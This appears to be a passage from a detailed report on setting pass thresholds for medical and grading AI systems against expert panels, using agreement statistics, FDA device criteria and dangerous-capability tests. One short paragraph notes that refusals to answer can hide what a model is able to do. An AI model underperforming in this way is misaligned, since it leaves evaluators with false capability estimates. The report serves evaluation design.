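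*Discrepancy Ratio* (Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, 2020) proposes making the same comparison as a ratio instead of a difference. It divides how far the model's predictions differ from the experts' answers by how far the experts differ from each other. For yes-or-no questions, the paper shows that evaluators can calculate the ratio from summary statistics, without individual labels. On two medical imaging tasks, the ratio indicated that the paper's models did better than the best human experts in the data.

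"Better" here means closer to the experts as a group, and a model can get closer by giving middling answers. If three experts rate a case 2, 3 and 4, they differ from each other by 1.33 on average. An AI that answers 3 differs from them by only 0.67 on average. The middle answer is probably the best one if the experts' ratings vary because of slips. But if the experts have different standards, as the three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did, the middle answer may not fit any expert's standard.

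Hu and colleagues at the FDA use the Dice coefficient to measure how much two outlines of an organ or tumour overlap. The coefficient is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so identical outlines score 1 and separate ones score 0. For each image, they calculate the average dissimilarity (1 minus Dice) between the AI and each expert, and subtract the average dissimilarity between pairs of experts. They then average these differences over all the images.

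Suppose three radiologists outline a lung nodule, and their outlines have an average Dice score of 0.82 with each other and 0.79 with the AI's. Subtracting each score from 1 gives an average disagreement of 0.18 among the radiologists and 0.21 between them and the AI, so the result for that image is 0.21 − 0.18 = 0.03. With this comparison, there is no need to justify a fixed requirement such as "Dice of at least 0.80", which might be too easy for a kidney and impossible for a blurred tumour.

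However, their method tests for evidence against the hypothesis that the AI and the panel agree equally well. Hu and colleagues warn that a confidence interval that includes zero does not show that the two are the same. To turn the method into a pass threshold, the evaluators would need to add a margin, such as requiring the upper bound to be below 0.05, and justify the number they chose.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

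Many of the people who now want to replace an expert with an AI want it to grade other AI systems. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed a pass-or-fail procedure for this. It needs at least three human graders and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all graded:

1. Leave out one grader. For each item, work out what share of the remaining graders gave the same answer as the AI, and what share gave the same answer as the person left out. For numerical scores, use the distance from the remaining graders' scores instead.
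2. Count the items on which the AI matched the others at least as well as the person did, and the items on which the person matched them at least as well as the AI did. Ties count for both.
3. Subtract an allowance from the person's share, because the AI is cheaper. The suggested allowance is 0.2 if the graders are experts, 0.15 if they are trained workers and 0.1 if they are crowd workers.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether the AI's share is significantly higher than the person's reduced share. If it is, the AI "wins" against that person.
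5. Repeat for every grader, with a correction for running several tests. The winning rate is the share of graders the AI beats, and the AI passes if this is at least 0.5.

The size of the allowance can decide whether the AI passes. Suppose that on 100 items, the AI matches the other graders better than Dr A does on 10, Dr A matches them better on 18, and they tie on 72. The AI does at least as well as Dr A on 82% of items, and Dr A does at least as well as the AI on 90%. With an allowance of 0.2, the AI has to beat 70%, and its 12-point lead is about 2.3 standard errors, so it wins. With an allowance of 0.1, it has to beat 80%, and its 2-point lead could easily be chance. If the results were the same for every doctor on the panel, the AI would pass with a perfect winning rate under the larger allowance, even though every doctor matched their colleagues better than it did.

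Some allowance is necessary because, without one, an AI exactly as good as the graders could not show a significant lead. In Calderon and colleagues' simulations, such an AI passed on fewer than 50 items when the allowance was 0.2, but did not pass when it was below 0.1. The choice of allowance can decide the result. Across their ten real datasets, nearly all models failed with an allowance below 0.05, and nearly all passed with one above 0.3.

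The suggested allowances make sense for research projects, where expert time is the main cost. They are harder to defend in medicine, because they give the AI the most leeway when it replaces the most expert people. Calderon and colleagues accept any value researchers can justify, including one based on the consequences of mistakes, and suggest requiring a higher winning rate when the stakes are high. A hospital should probably set the allowance by the harm an error could do and consider the savings separately.

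The experiments used language models from 2024, but two of the results apply to any model. On photographs of skin lesions, every model that could read images passed the tests on colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A single pass for "lesion grading" would have hidden this weakness.

Lopsided grades can also skew the test. On one criterion for rating summaries, the human graders gave the top score 89% of the time. Mistral's model also gave mostly top scores, and it passed easily. More discriminating models gave the top score only about 30% of the time and did far worse. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving the rarer grades more weight. Without this correction, an AI could pass a screening task by hardly ever finding anything.

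### AltRA-Test

The Alternative Annotator Test needs the same people to grade many items, but busy experts often grade only a few each. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) presents a version without this requirement, developed by the original test's three creators and others. This version needs at least three human answers per item but no record of who gave them.

The evaluators draw a random sample of the items, with repeats allowed, and pick three human answers for each item. They calculate Krippendorff's alpha for this all-human panel, then replace one of the three answers on every item with the AI's and calculate alpha again. They repeat this several hundred times. The AI passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, the mixed panel's alpha is higher than the human panel's alpha minus a set margin.

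The margin is 10% of the human panel's disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If alpha is 0.60, the disagreement is 0.40 and the margin is 0.04, so the mixed panel needs an alpha above 0.56. This lets the AI's own disagreement with people be more than 10% higher, because one in three pairs on the mixed panel still consists of two humans. If the AI gives each answer about as often as the humans do, it can disagree with them 15% more than they disagree with each other. In this example, alpha between the AI and a human could be as low as 0.54.

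To check whether the test makes the right decisions, Omar and colleagues simulated graders and an AI whose error rates they had set. They counted how often the test accepted an AI that was better than the graders and how often it accepted a worse one. The test accepted the better AI 88% of the time with 100 items, 94% with 150 and 98% with 200. It accepted a worse AI less than 5% of the time on average, but 8% of the time in one case where the AI was only slightly worse. At the same rate of wrong acceptances, it accepted the better AI more often than the Alternative Annotator Test did.

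The number of items needed was similar in real data. Omar and colleagues took models that passed with 300 items and calculated the fewest items each would have needed to pass. The median was 111. But yes-or-no questions need more, because two graders will often agree on them by luck. Even with 200 items, the test accepted only 82% of the better AIs when there were two possible answers, compared with at least 98% when there were four or more. Many medical decisions are yes-or-no, so a hospital should plan on more than 100 items.

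Across 20 real datasets and 18 models, 35% of the combinations passed with the default prompting method. This rose to 47% when each model could use whichever of up to five methods worked best. Some of that increase may be luck, since trying several methods gives a model more chances to pass. When a test has a pass threshold, the developers should choose the prompt using separate cases and fix it before the test.

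One dataset, of photographs of everyday objects, had known correct answers. The average human grader was right 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompting method were at least that accurate, and eight of them passed the test, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when human graders are usually right, but it doesn't show what happens when they are often wrong.

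### How closely AI judges agree with experts

Developers often defend an AI judge by reporting that it agrees with experts almost as well as they agree with each other. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark in which professionals compare pieces of work from their own occupation, such as a legal brief or an engineering design, without knowing who or what produced them. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an AI judge that OpenAI had trained to imitate the experts agreed with them on 66%.

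A 5-point gap in agreement can mean a larger gap in accuracy. Suppose that every comparison has two options, one of them right, and that errors are independent. Experts who agree with each other 71% of the time are then each right about 82% of the time. An AI judge that agrees with them 66% of the time is right about 75% of the time, so it makes over 40% more mistakes than an expert. Real comparisons of professional work also involve taste, so these accuracies are only illustrative. OpenAI does not consider the judge a full substitute for experts, but offers it because it is faster and cheaper than experts, who needed more than an hour for each comparison.

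Agreement on HealthBench, also from OpenAI, is usually measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 score for criteria that an answer meets and the F1 score for criteria that it does not. Borgohain and Mariathas report 0.709 for a judge based on GPT-4.1, while agreement between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 depending on the theme. They argue that the judge's score mostly reflects the physicians' disagreement, which limits how high any judge can score. That is plausible, but a judge can also make mistakes that this disagreement doesn't explain. Evaluators could look for them in cases where the physicians were unanimous.

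Newer benchmarks report similar levels of human agreement. In *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026), which adapts part of HealthBench to Japanese healthcare, pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgements, with a kappa of 0.51 and an F1 of 0.756. Translating the cases and adapting them to local practice did not remove the disagreement.

| Benchmark | Agreement between experts | Agreement between AI judge and experts |
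|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 71% | 66% |
| HealthBench | Macro F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, by theme | Macro F1 of 0.709 |

Some reports use one measure for agreement among experts and another for the AI's agreement with them, so the two figures cannot be compared. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes AI judges that the company Forum AI built to assess news answers. For political neutrality, the experts' alpha was 0.72 and the AI judge's F1 against the expert consensus was 0.86. For source quality, the alphas were 0.83 and 0.69, and the F1 scores were 0.81 and 0.97.

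The higher F1 scores do not mean that the judge was more reliable than the experts, because alpha corrects for chance and F1 does not. If 95% of the items were positive, a judge that labeled every item positive would have an F1 of 0.97. Agreeing with a consensus is also easier than agreeing with a single expert, because a consensus contains fewer errors. A fair comparison would score each expert and the AI with the same measure, against the same people.

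Even when the AI judge and the experts are scored on the same measure, a test needs more than their two scores. If the judge scores 66% and the experts 71%, the judge might pass when the allowed gap is 10 points and fail when it is 3. The result would also depend on how many comparisons each score is based on.

### What a pass depends on

Tests that compare the AI with a panel can show that the AI behaves like one more expert, but not that the experts are right. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the answers are categories, the ideal judge for their test always gives the graders' majority answer, even in cases where the majority is wrong.

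The equivalence index has the same weakness. If every reader measures the hip angle 3 degrees too high, the gaps between readers stay the same, and an AI with the same bias gets no penalty. An AI that measures the angle correctly adds 3² = 9 square degrees to its index, which is all that a 3-degree margin allows. These tests can therefore penalise an AI for being more accurate than the panel.

In one of Omar and colleagues' simulations, the human graders tended to choose the same wrong answer when they made a mistake. AltRA-Test accepted every better AI that shared this tendency but only 91% of those that did not. The non-inferiority test avoids this problem only if its reference standard comes from an independent source, such as a biopsy, rather than the same experts' opinions.

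Loose panels are also easier to join. Consider an AI that is right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors:

| Each expert is right | Experts agree with each other | AI agrees with an expert |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 74% |
| 75% | 62.5% | 65% |

The AI falls 8 points short of the first panel and does better than the second. A developer could therefore get a pass by recruiting weaker experts or giving them vague instructions. Calderon and colleagues warn about this kind of misuse and ask researchers to publish the graders' qualifications, how much they agreed, and their answers. Unreliable graders also make the results noisier, so an AI that is no better than they are will need more items to pass, but this does little to stop a developer who can afford a larger test.

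AltRA-Test adds to the problem by widening its margin when the humans disagree more. The mixed panel may lose up to 0.01 when the humans' alpha is 0.90, and up to 0.08 when it is 0.20. In simulations, an AI that answered at random never passed when the humans' alpha was above 0.1, but passed 62% to 92% of the time when it was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.2. The psychiatrists' alpha of −0.203 on boundaries would rule out the test for that criterion.

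An alpha of 0.2 keeps out random answers, but it is far too low to show that a panel is fit to set a medical standard. A pass threshold that relies on one of these tests should therefore include a separate requirement for the panel, such as a minimum accuracy on cases with an external test result. If the panel fails this requirement, the evaluators should not run the test on the AI.

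## Choosing the number

A fixed minimum, a comparison with human graders and a limit on harm can lead to opposite pass-or-fail decisions on the same results, so whoever sets a pass threshold has to choose a method as well as a number.

### A fixed minimum: the IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR is software that reads photographs of the retina and reports whether a person with diabetes has more than mild retinopathy, without a doctor checking the images. In 2018 it became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA authorised in any field of medicine. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study behind that decision. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 people with diabetes, and practice staff with four hours' training took the photographs for the software. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic images of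 the same eyes. Three readers at a specialist centre graded those images, and their majority vote was the reference standard.

The paper gives two sets of target figures, which are easy to confuse:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | 75% | 77.5% |
| Alternative hypothesis | 85% | 82.5% |
| Observed result | 87.4% (173 of 198) | 89.5% (556 of 621) |
| Lower confidence bound (one-sided, 97.5%) | 81.1% | 86.5% |

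The pass threshold was the null hypothesis. To succeed, the trial had to show with high confidence that the true sensitivity was above 75% and the true specificity above 77.5%. The alternative hypotheses, 85% and 82.5%, were the performance the researchers assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. However, the paper's abstract presents these higher figures as the endpoints that the software exceeded, with results of 87.2% and 90.7% after statistical adjustment.

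With 198 diseased patients, IDx-DR needed to score about 81% to reject a sensitivity of 75%, and would have needed about 90% to show that its true sensitivity was above 85%. The trial therefore gives good evidence that IDx-DR catches more than 81% of cases, but not that it catches more than 85%. An auditor who reads "sensitivity must exceed 85%" should ask whether the score or its lower confidence bound has to exceed 85%.

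The pass threshold should also specify how to count missing results and rejected photographs, because a developer could otherwise improve the score by making the software reject more photographs. The reading centre could not complete its grading for 40 participants. When Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the results as if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower bound of 76.7%, which is still a pass. The software rejected the photographs of another 33 participants as too poor, ten of whom had the disease. Counting those ten as misses would lower the observed sensitivity from 87.4% to 83.2%, although a sensible clinic would refer anyone whose photographs the software could not read. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, a 2026 comparison with ophthalmologists' examinations, likewise found lower sensitivity and specificity when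 it included patients with missing or unreadable images.

Abràmoff and colleagues say they based their figures on regulatory requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. They also mention earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining patients' eyes reached average sensitivities of only 33%, 34% and 73% on the same grading scale. Those results come from other patients, so they are a weak human baseline, but they suggest that a minimum of 75% was not lenient compared with ordinary practice.

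### What the FDA requires now

The FDA has not turned the IDx-DR figures into a general rule. Its regulation for this type of software requires companies to report sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values with confidence intervals, but sets no minimum for any of them. A later retinopathy device, AEYE-DS, had different goals. Its lower confidence bounds had to exceed 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, according to the FDA's 2022 summary, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces. The software found 53 of 57 diseased patients, so its sensitivity was 93.0% with a lower bound of 83.3%. If it had missed one more patient, the bound would have fallen to about 81.1% and the device would have failed. When the threshold is high and the study includes few diseased patients, the result can depend heavily on chance.

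Shrestha (2025), in *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria*, looked for pass thresholds in the public summaries of 784 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. The median requirement was 0.80 for both sensitivity and specificity, and 0.85 for kappa. The devices usually did better than required, with a median sensitivity of 0.896 and specificity of 0.925. These figures are approximate, because Shrestha extracted them with AI and checked only a sample, and they come only from successful applications.

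Manufacturers propose their own thresholds, and the FDA can demand higher ones. Shrestha, whose firm prepares FDA applications, advises companies to start from 0.80 and then look for evidence to justify it. If an earlier device's summary gives its results but not its threshold, he suggests subtracting 0.1 from its sensitivity or specificity and rounding to the nearest 0.05. This advice is useful for getting a device cleared, but the resulting number has little to do with how much the device's errors would harm patients. A sensitivity of 80% means missing one case in five, which may be tolerable for a mild rash but disastrous for a stroke.

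Shrestha also lists what a company can do if its device fails: improve the software, exclude a problematic group of patients from the label, change the method of analysis, or lower the threshold and find a justification. Some of these changes may be reasonable, but a company that makes them after seeing the results and then reuses the same test cases no longer has a fair test. An auditor should ask for every earlier version of the threshold, with dates. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside company locked the software before the study began and kept the results from the developer until the data were final.

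The FDA is still asking for ideas on generative AI, which can answer in open-ended text. Its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published in August 2026, is a discussion paper and has no force as guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper proposes that companies set their acceptance criteria in advance and scale their evidence to the risk, which depends on how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong answer would be. Where no single answer is correct, companies could compare the software with the consensus of a clinician panel or with "a median clinician in practice". The panel's consensus would usually be a much stricter standard.

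The FDA's discussion paper does not set a pass threshold. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper leaves open how much scrutiny each level of risk would need. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that it skips the earlier question of how companies should write the design requirements from which acceptance criteria follow. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the agency has made AI guidance a priority for fiscal year 2027. Until more definite guidance appears, developers will have to justify their own thresholds.

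### A rule based on human graders: essay scoring

Companies that run large examinations have used software to score essays for decades, and they often judge it by comparison with human graders. The best-known rule comes from a 2012 framework by David Williamson and colleagues at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. It mainly requires that the software's agreement with a human grader, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, be at least 0.70 and no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human graders. This measure counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The usual justification for 0.70 is that a correlation of that size accounts for about half of the variation in the human scores, since 0.70² = 0.49.

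Which part decides the result depends on how well the graders agree:

| Kappa between two graders | Lowest kappa the software may have |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 |

When graders agree poorly, the software has to agree with a person better than another person does. A testing company therefore cannot make the test easy just by hiring careless graders. This requirement can also fail good software, because careless graders' mistakes lower everyone's agreement with them. The framework also checks that the software's average score stays within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average, so that it does not mark everyone too harshly or too generously.

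Weighted kappa is still in use. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which evaluated an automated engine alongside hand scoring, uses both weighted kappa and the rate of exact agreement. But weighted kappa treats a human score as the right answer, so the software is marked down whenever the human grader makes a mistake.

An alternative called proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) tries to remove the graders' errors from the calculation. It compares the software with an essay's "true score", meaning the average it would receive from a very large number of graders:

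PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared error against the true scores) / (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means the software predicts the true scores perfectly, and 0 means it does no better than giving every essay the average score. Nobody can observe the true scores, but two independent grades per essay are enough to estimate both parts of the fraction. Half the mean squared difference between the two graders' scores estimates one grader's error variance. The evaluators subtract this from both the software's mean squared error against a single grader and the variance of a single grader's scores.

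Suppose the scores from one grader have a variance of 1.00 and the mean squared difference between two graders is 0.60. A grader's error variance is then 0.30, which leaves 0.70 as the variance of the true scores. If the software's mean squared error against one grader is 0.44, its error against the true scores is 0.44 − 0.30 = 0.14, and its PRMSE is 1 − 0.14/0.70 = 0.80. The same calculation for a human grader gives 1 − 0.30/0.70 = 0.57.

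Weighted kappa would make the software look almost equal to a human grader, even though the software's error against the true scores is less than half the grader's. The kappa between two graders would be 0.70. The kappa between the software and a grader would be 0.72 if the software's scores have the same average as the graders' and a variance of 0.56.

*Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) recommends PRMSE for this reason and suggests comparing the software's PRMSE with a second human grader's. It also notes that the main practical drawback is needing more than one human score for at least some essays. The correction assumes that graders' errors are independent, so it cannot remove a bias that all the graders share, such as giving too much credit to long essays.

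### Weighing misses against false alarms

Fixed minimums and human-relative rules usually set separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity. An AI that does better than the experts on one and worse on the other will fail, even if patients would be better off with it. Someone has to decide how bad each kind of error is to determine whether patients would be better off.

Suppose 10% of the people in a screening programme have the disease. The experts have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, and the AI has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 82%. Per 1,000 people, the results are:

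| | Experts | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 15 | 10 |
| False alarms | 90 | 162 |
| Correct answers | 89.5% | 82.8% |

The AI misses five fewer cases than the experts but raises 72 more false alarms, so it is right less often. It does less harm than the experts if one miss is worse than 72/5 = 14.4 false alarms. A patient group that thinks a missed cancer is as bad as 50 unnecessary appointments would choose the AI. A hospital manager with a long waiting list might put the figure at 10 and choose the experts. The two could disagree about whether the AI should pass even if they agreed on every fact about the test.

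It helps to include the options of referring everyone and referring nobody. If a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the totals per 1,000 people are:

| One miss is as bad as | Experts | AI | Refer everyone | Refer nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 false alarms | 165 | 212 | 900 | 500 |
| 10 false alarms | 240 | 262 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 20 false alarms | 390 | 362 | 900 | 2,000 |
| 50 false alarms | 840 | 662 | 900 | 5,000 |
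| 100 false alarms | 1,590 | 1,162 | 900 | 10,000 |

The AI is the best option only if a missed case is as bad as between 14.4 and 73.8 false alarms. Above 73.8, it is better to send everyone to a specialist without testing them. The claim that no number of false alarms could outweigh a missed case is therefore an argument for sending everyone to a specialist rather than for using the AI.

The break-even point also depends on how common the disease is. The general formula is:

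break-even ratio = (people without the disease / people with it) × (loss of specificity / gain in sensitivity)

At 10% prevalence, the break-even ratio is 9 × 0.08/0.05 = 14.4. It rises to 30.4 at 5% prevalence and falls to 6.4 at 20%, so the same software could reasonably pass in a specialist clinic and fail in a general screening programme. The estimate is also subject to the test's sampling error. If the AI's true gain in sensitivity were 3 points instead of 5, the ratio at 10% prevalence would be 24.

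Before anyone argues about values, the evaluators should check whether a different cut-off would make that argument unnecessary. With a higher cut-off, the AI might match or beat the experts on both kinds of error. The evaluators should choose the new cut-off using separate cases, then test it again.

Decision curve analysis repeats this kind of calculation over a range of cost ratios. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 6,904 retinal photographs from a hospital in Seoul. Normally two specialists read each photograph and a third settles disagreements. The researchers calculated what would have happened if an AI had replaced one of the first two readers. For diabetic retinopathy and blocked retinal veins, the net benefit hardly changed.

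The specialists found it harder to agree on age-related macular degeneration, a disease of the central retina. The all-human arrangement had a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 100%. The best combination of the AI and two specialists had a sensitivity of 95.0%, and no combination's specificity fell below 97.8%. With 949 diseased photographs out of 6,678, the best combination does less harm than the all-human arrangement if a miss is worse than about 1.3 false alarms. That threshold would be lower if the combination's specificity was above 97.8%. Almost anyone would consider a miss worse than that, so disagreement about the exact ratio would not matter. The same specialists' readings also fed into the reference standard, which probably made the all-human arrangement look more accurate than it was.

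However, the study also shows why the sensitivity a cut-off is meant to achieve still has to be tested. The developers had chosen cut-offs meant to give the AI a sensitivity of 99%, but on these photographs the AI alone reached 92.9% for macular degeneration and 93.1% for diabetic retinopathy.

### When judges disagree about the threshold

Many examination boards set their pass marks using a method that the psychologist William Angoff described in 1971. Each judge imagines a candidate who is only just good enough to pass. For each question, the judge estimates the probability that this borderline candidate would answer correctly. The sum of these probabilities is the judge's cut score, and the average of the judges' cut scores becomes the pass mark.

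To use the method for an AI that does medical triage, the judges could imagine a nurse who is just safe enough to work unsupervised. Suppose five judges arrive at cut scores of 70, 74, 78, 82 and 86 out of 100. The mean is 78 and the standard deviation is 6.3, so the standard error of the mean is 6.3/√5 = 2.8. With only five judges, a 95% confidence interval for the mean runs from about 70 to 86. An AI that scores 80 would pass if the mean were the pass mark, and three of the five judges would pass it, but a different panel could easily have set a pass mark above 80.

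One option is to move the pass mark one standard error toward the safer mistake. If approving a bad system is worse than rejecting a good one, the pass mark rises to 80.8, and the AI that scored 80 fails. Adding judges would also reduce the standard error. With 20 judges who varied as much as these five, it would be about 1.4.

Critics doubt that people can make the estimates the method requires. James Impara and Barbara Plake tested this in 1998 by asking 26 teachers to predict how their own pupils would do on each question of a science test. The teachers were not very accurate about their pupils as a whole and were less accurate about the borderline ones. In 1993, a panel of the US National Academy of Education called the method "fundamentally flawed" after studying its use in national school tests. Defenders reply that judges do better with training, discussion and data on how real candidates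 performed, and that every other method also depends on judgement at some point. Discussion brings the judges' cut scores closer together, but this may only mean that the less confident judges gave in.

A test score is harder to interpret for an AI than for a person. A borderline nurse will usually get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong, so a score of 78 out of 100 gives some idea of which cases they can handle. An AI can reach 78 by solving many hard cases and failing several that any nurse would get right. The judges should therefore mark the questions that a barely competent person would almost never miss, and the evaluators should report the AI's score on these separately.

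Averaging is a poor solution if the judges differ about values. Suppose five judges say that a miss is as bad as 5, 10, 12, 20 and 50 false alarms. In the screening example, the AI passes if the ratio is above 14.4, so it passes if we use the mean of their answers (19.4) and fails if we use the median (12). The mean is above 14.4 only because one judge said 50, whereas the median would still be 12 if that judge had said 20 or 500. There is no statistical test for which rule is fairer, so whoever is accountable for the decision should choose the rule before the AI is tested and publish each judge's answer.

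Evaluators often do not need to settle the judges' disagreement. If the AI meets the strictest judge's threshold or fails the most lenient judge's, every threshold gives the same result. It therefore makes sense to check the AI against each judge's threshold first, and to reconcile the judges only if the results differ.

### How many cases a safety claim needs

A pass threshold should apply to a confidence bound rather than to the score itself, as in the IDx-DR trial. The lower bound must be above the threshold for measures where higher is better, such as sensitivity, and the upper bound must be below it for the rate of serious errors.

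Suppose an AI makes no serious errors in 250 cases. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, so a rate of 1.2% is still compatible with the result at the usual level of confidence. A quick approximation is to divide 3 by the number of cases. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the evaluators need about 300 cases with no serious errors. If they want to allow for some errors, they need more:

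| Serious errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The smallest test takes less work but rejects many good systems. An AI with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 cases without a serious error, and a 46% chance of making three or fewer in 773 cases. An AI with a rate of 0.1% would pass the smaller test 74% of the time and the larger one 99% of the time. The evaluators have to choose the number of cases and the number of permitted errors before they start. Otherwise a developer whose system fails at case 280 can ask for another 200 cases, and keep adding more until the system passes.

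These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of those the AI will handle, and that the graders notice every serious error. If the graders notice only 80% of serious errors and find none in 250 cases, the true rate could still be about 1.5%.

### Separate vetoes for serious errors

An average score lets many good answers make up for a dangerous one. If a chatbot gives sound advice in 490 of 500 conversations, it scores 98%, whether the other ten answers are unhelpful or tell people with chest pain to stay at home. The evaluators should list the serious errors in advance and set a limit for each type, which the AI has to meet however well it does on everything else.

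The limit on serious errors should be a maximum rate, checked against an upper confidence bound, rather than "no serious errors in the test." A system that makes no serious errors in 50 cases could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. Checking the rate this way can take many cases if dangerous situations are rare. If 5% of conversations involve an emergency, evaluators would need about 6,000 conversations to get 300 emergencies. Building a separate set of 300 emergencies and reporting the error rate within that set takes less work.

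Each veto also needs a matching check for the opposite mistake, because an AI can avoid missing emergencies by sending everyone to hospital. The FDA's discussion paper treats both kinds of mistake as failures. According to Innolitics, the proposed tests would check for software that escalates too little or too much, and would penalise unnecessary refusals to answer.

Every additional requirement makes it harder for a good system to pass. If an AI has a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent requirements, it has only a 59% chance of meeting them all. This is a reason to limit vetoes to errors that would change the decision and to run a larger test, but not to let the AI pass after meeting only four of the five.

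Experts will also disagree about which errors are serious. A practical rule is that an answer goes to adjudication if any grader flags it as dangerous, even if the others approved it. Under a majority vote, a warning about a wrong dose would be discarded if only one grader noticed the error.

### Dangerous capabilities reverse the cautious choice

Some tests measure abilities that could do great harm, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon. If an AI reaches expert level on one of these tests, the developer has to add safeguards. A high score is the bad result on these tests, so several choices that make an ordinary threshold safer have the opposite effect here.

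| | AI that would do an expert's work | AI that might have a dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching expert level | Permits use | Triggers safeguards |
| Cautious confidence bound | Lower bound must be above the threshold | Upper bound must be below the threshold |
| Cautious human baseline | Strong experts | Weaker experts |
| If the test is too small | The AI is not approved | The safeguards apply |

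Suppose experts score 60% on a test of 100 questions and the AI scores 55%. The one-sided 95% bounds on the AI's score are about 47% and 63%. If the test is meant to decide whether the AI can replace the experts, the AI fails, because the lower bound is below 60% and the result doesn't show that the AI is as good as they are. If the test measures a dangerous ability, the developer should add the safeguards, because the upper bound is above 60% and the result doesn't rule out that the AI is as good as the experts.

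Mistakes in the reference standard are more dangerous when the test is for a harmful ability. If an AI answers 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly, but the answer key is wrong on a random 10% of them, the AI will score only 82%. With a threshold of 85%, a hospital would reject a good product, which is rarely a disaster, but a developer testing for a dangerous ability would wrongly conclude that the AI was below the threshold. Poor prompts, missing tools and refusals to answer can lead to the same error by hiding what a model is able to do.

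OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, a safety report published in August 2025, describes a test that asked models to find mistakes in unpublished laboratory procedures. Twelve scientists with PhDs took the same test, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as an indicative threshold. A threshold above most of the experts' scores would be cautious for an AI meant to replace a laboratory scientist, but it is lenient in a test for dangerous abilities, because a model could match the typical expert and still be below it.

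OpenAI applied its safeguards for high biological capability to GPT-5's reasoning model as a precaution, rather than letting that number decide. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. This is a sensible default when tests cannot rule out the danger, but the same safeguards can block legitimate biologists. Whoever sets the threshold has to weigh blocked research against a possible catastrophe, so a missed danger should count for far more relative to a false alarm than it does in any medical screening.

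## What agreement scores show once the AI is better than its graders

When an AI is clearly worse than the experts who grade it, most of its disagreements with them are its own mistakes, so its agreement score is a fair guide to its quality. As the AI improves, more of the disagreements are the experts' mistakes. If the AI is right on 95% of cases and each expert on 90%, with independent errors, the expert is wrong in about two-thirds of their disagreements, but the score still counts all of them against the AI.

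### The agreement equation

Suppose every case has a correct yes-or-no answer, the AI gives it with probability *p* and a grader gives it with probability *q*. If their errors are independent, both are right on a share *pq* of cases and both are wrong on (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), so:

agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

With graders who are right 90% of the time, this gives:

| The AI is right | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
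|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 2% | 74% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 0.5% | 86% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |

An AI that makes half as many mistakes as the experts scores only 4 points higher on agreement than one that equals them. Each extra point of accuracy adds 2*q* − 1 points of agreement, where *q* is the graders' accuracy. That is 0.8 points with these graders and 0.5 with graders who are right 75% of the time.

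The compressed scale also makes superiority harder to prove. Evaluators who know the true answers need about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of showing that an AI with 95% accuracy is more than 90% accurate. If they have only one grader's answers, they must distinguish 86% agreement from 82%, which takes about 530 cases for the same chance.

### Human agreement is not a ceiling

In a 2017 review, Mayla Boguslav and Kevin Cohen found 20 systems that had scored above the level of agreement between two people, which many researchers treat as the highest score a machine can reach. They found no evidence for this limit. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) cite the review in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* and trace the claim that this limit exists through journals, university lectures and textbook slides.

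The table shows why the claim is wrong. Two graders who are each right 90% of the time agree on 82% of cases, because both make mistakes. An AI that makes fewer mistakes disagrees with each grader less often, so its agreement score can be as high as 90%.

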